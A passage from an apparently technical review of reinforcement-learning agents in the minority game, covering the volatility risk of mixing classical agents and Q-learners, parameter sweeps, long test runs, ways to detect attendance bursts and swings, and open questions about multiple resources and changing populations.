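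The best mixture is therefore a risky place to operate. With 219 classical agents and 82 Q-learners, the classical share is 72.8 percent, and ten more classical agents would raise it to 73.6 percent, above the 73 percent threshold. Close to the threshold, some runs with the same settings were quiet and others volatile. A designer would do better to accept a little more volatility and keep the classical share well below the threshold. The 73 percent figure also comes from one set of learning parameters and one memory length, and Zhang and colleagues could not derive it from theory.

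*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites this as the main result on mixed learning in the minority game. Mixtures of two decision rules also often beat either rule alone in the studies of cooperation it reviews. Those games reward agents for acting together, however, so they are weak evidence about crowding.

The review also describes agents that adjust their probabilities directly, without a table of values. Each agent's choices look nearly random and the agents don't sort themselves into fixed camps, yet volatility stays low because their choices are slightly negatively correlated. By the formula $1+(N-1)\bar\rho$, an average correlation of −0.005 is enough to halve the volatility of 101 agents, and −0.01 removes it. Such a population should also be fairer than one with a permanent loser, because no agent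 is tied to one side.

### Setting up and testing a learning population

A designer should vary the learning rate, the discount factor, the exploration rate and the starting table entries. The exploration values should cover a wide range on a logarithmic scale, because the useful temperatures for Zheng and colleagues' agents ran from 0.012 to 0.24, a factor of 20. The designer should also raise the exploration rate step by step and then lower it again. If the results differ on the way down, the system has two possible states at the same settings, and a disturbance could move it to the bad one.

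Tests have to be long because a run of 1,000 rounds could end during a calm stretch between bursts, or during a cycle that collapses later. Zheng and colleagues' 55,000 rounds would take about 15 hours at one choice per second, but 150 years at one per day. Agents that choose rarely would have to learn in a simulation, and the result would depend on how well the simulation matches the real system.

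Long averages hide bursts, so a monitor should record the largest deviation from an even split in each short stretch of rounds. If 5,001 agents chose between two options by coin flip, the number choosing either one would differ from half by more than 140 only about once in 16,000 rounds, so repeated larger deviations suggest a burst.

To detect swings that reverse every round, Zhang and colleagues score each even-numbered round $+1$ if attendance is above capacity and $-1$ if it is below, then average the scores. An average near $+1$ or $-1$ indicates a swing, and one near 0 indicates none. Attendance that stays on one side of capacity would also give $+1$ or $-1$, so a designer should compute the same average for odd-numbered rounds. The two averages have opposite signs if attendance is swinging and the same sign if it is steadily too high or too low.

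If the winning side has been alternating for a long time and then one side wins twice in a row, a burst may be about to start. This warning applies only to populations that alternate. In Zheng and colleagues' even split, the winner is random, so the same side harmlessly wins twice in a row about half the time.

None of these models has been run with more than two resources. With ten resources, the table in the 2024 model would have only 100 entries, because an agent's situation is just its last choice. Agents that track attendance, as Zheng and colleagues' do, would face about four trillion possible situations if 100 of them shared ten resources. They would need to use a summary of attendance instead, and nobody has tested whether they would still split evenly.

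Capacity is also constant in all of them. Once a population has sorted itself, the load on each resource stays the same from round to round, and a fishing ground can sustain that only if regrowth replaces the catch. If agents are rewarded by their catch, they may also respond too late, because a crowd can take nearly its full harvest until a stock is almost gone.

Agents also do not join or leave during a run. A newcomer with an empty table would at first choose at random, which does little harm if it is alone. A departure could matter more in Zheng and colleagues' model. If one of the fifty regular bar-goers leaves, attendance drops to 49 or 50, and the remaining agents have rarely used the table row for 49 since they settled. Their preferences in that row may not produce an even split, so they might have to sort themselves again.
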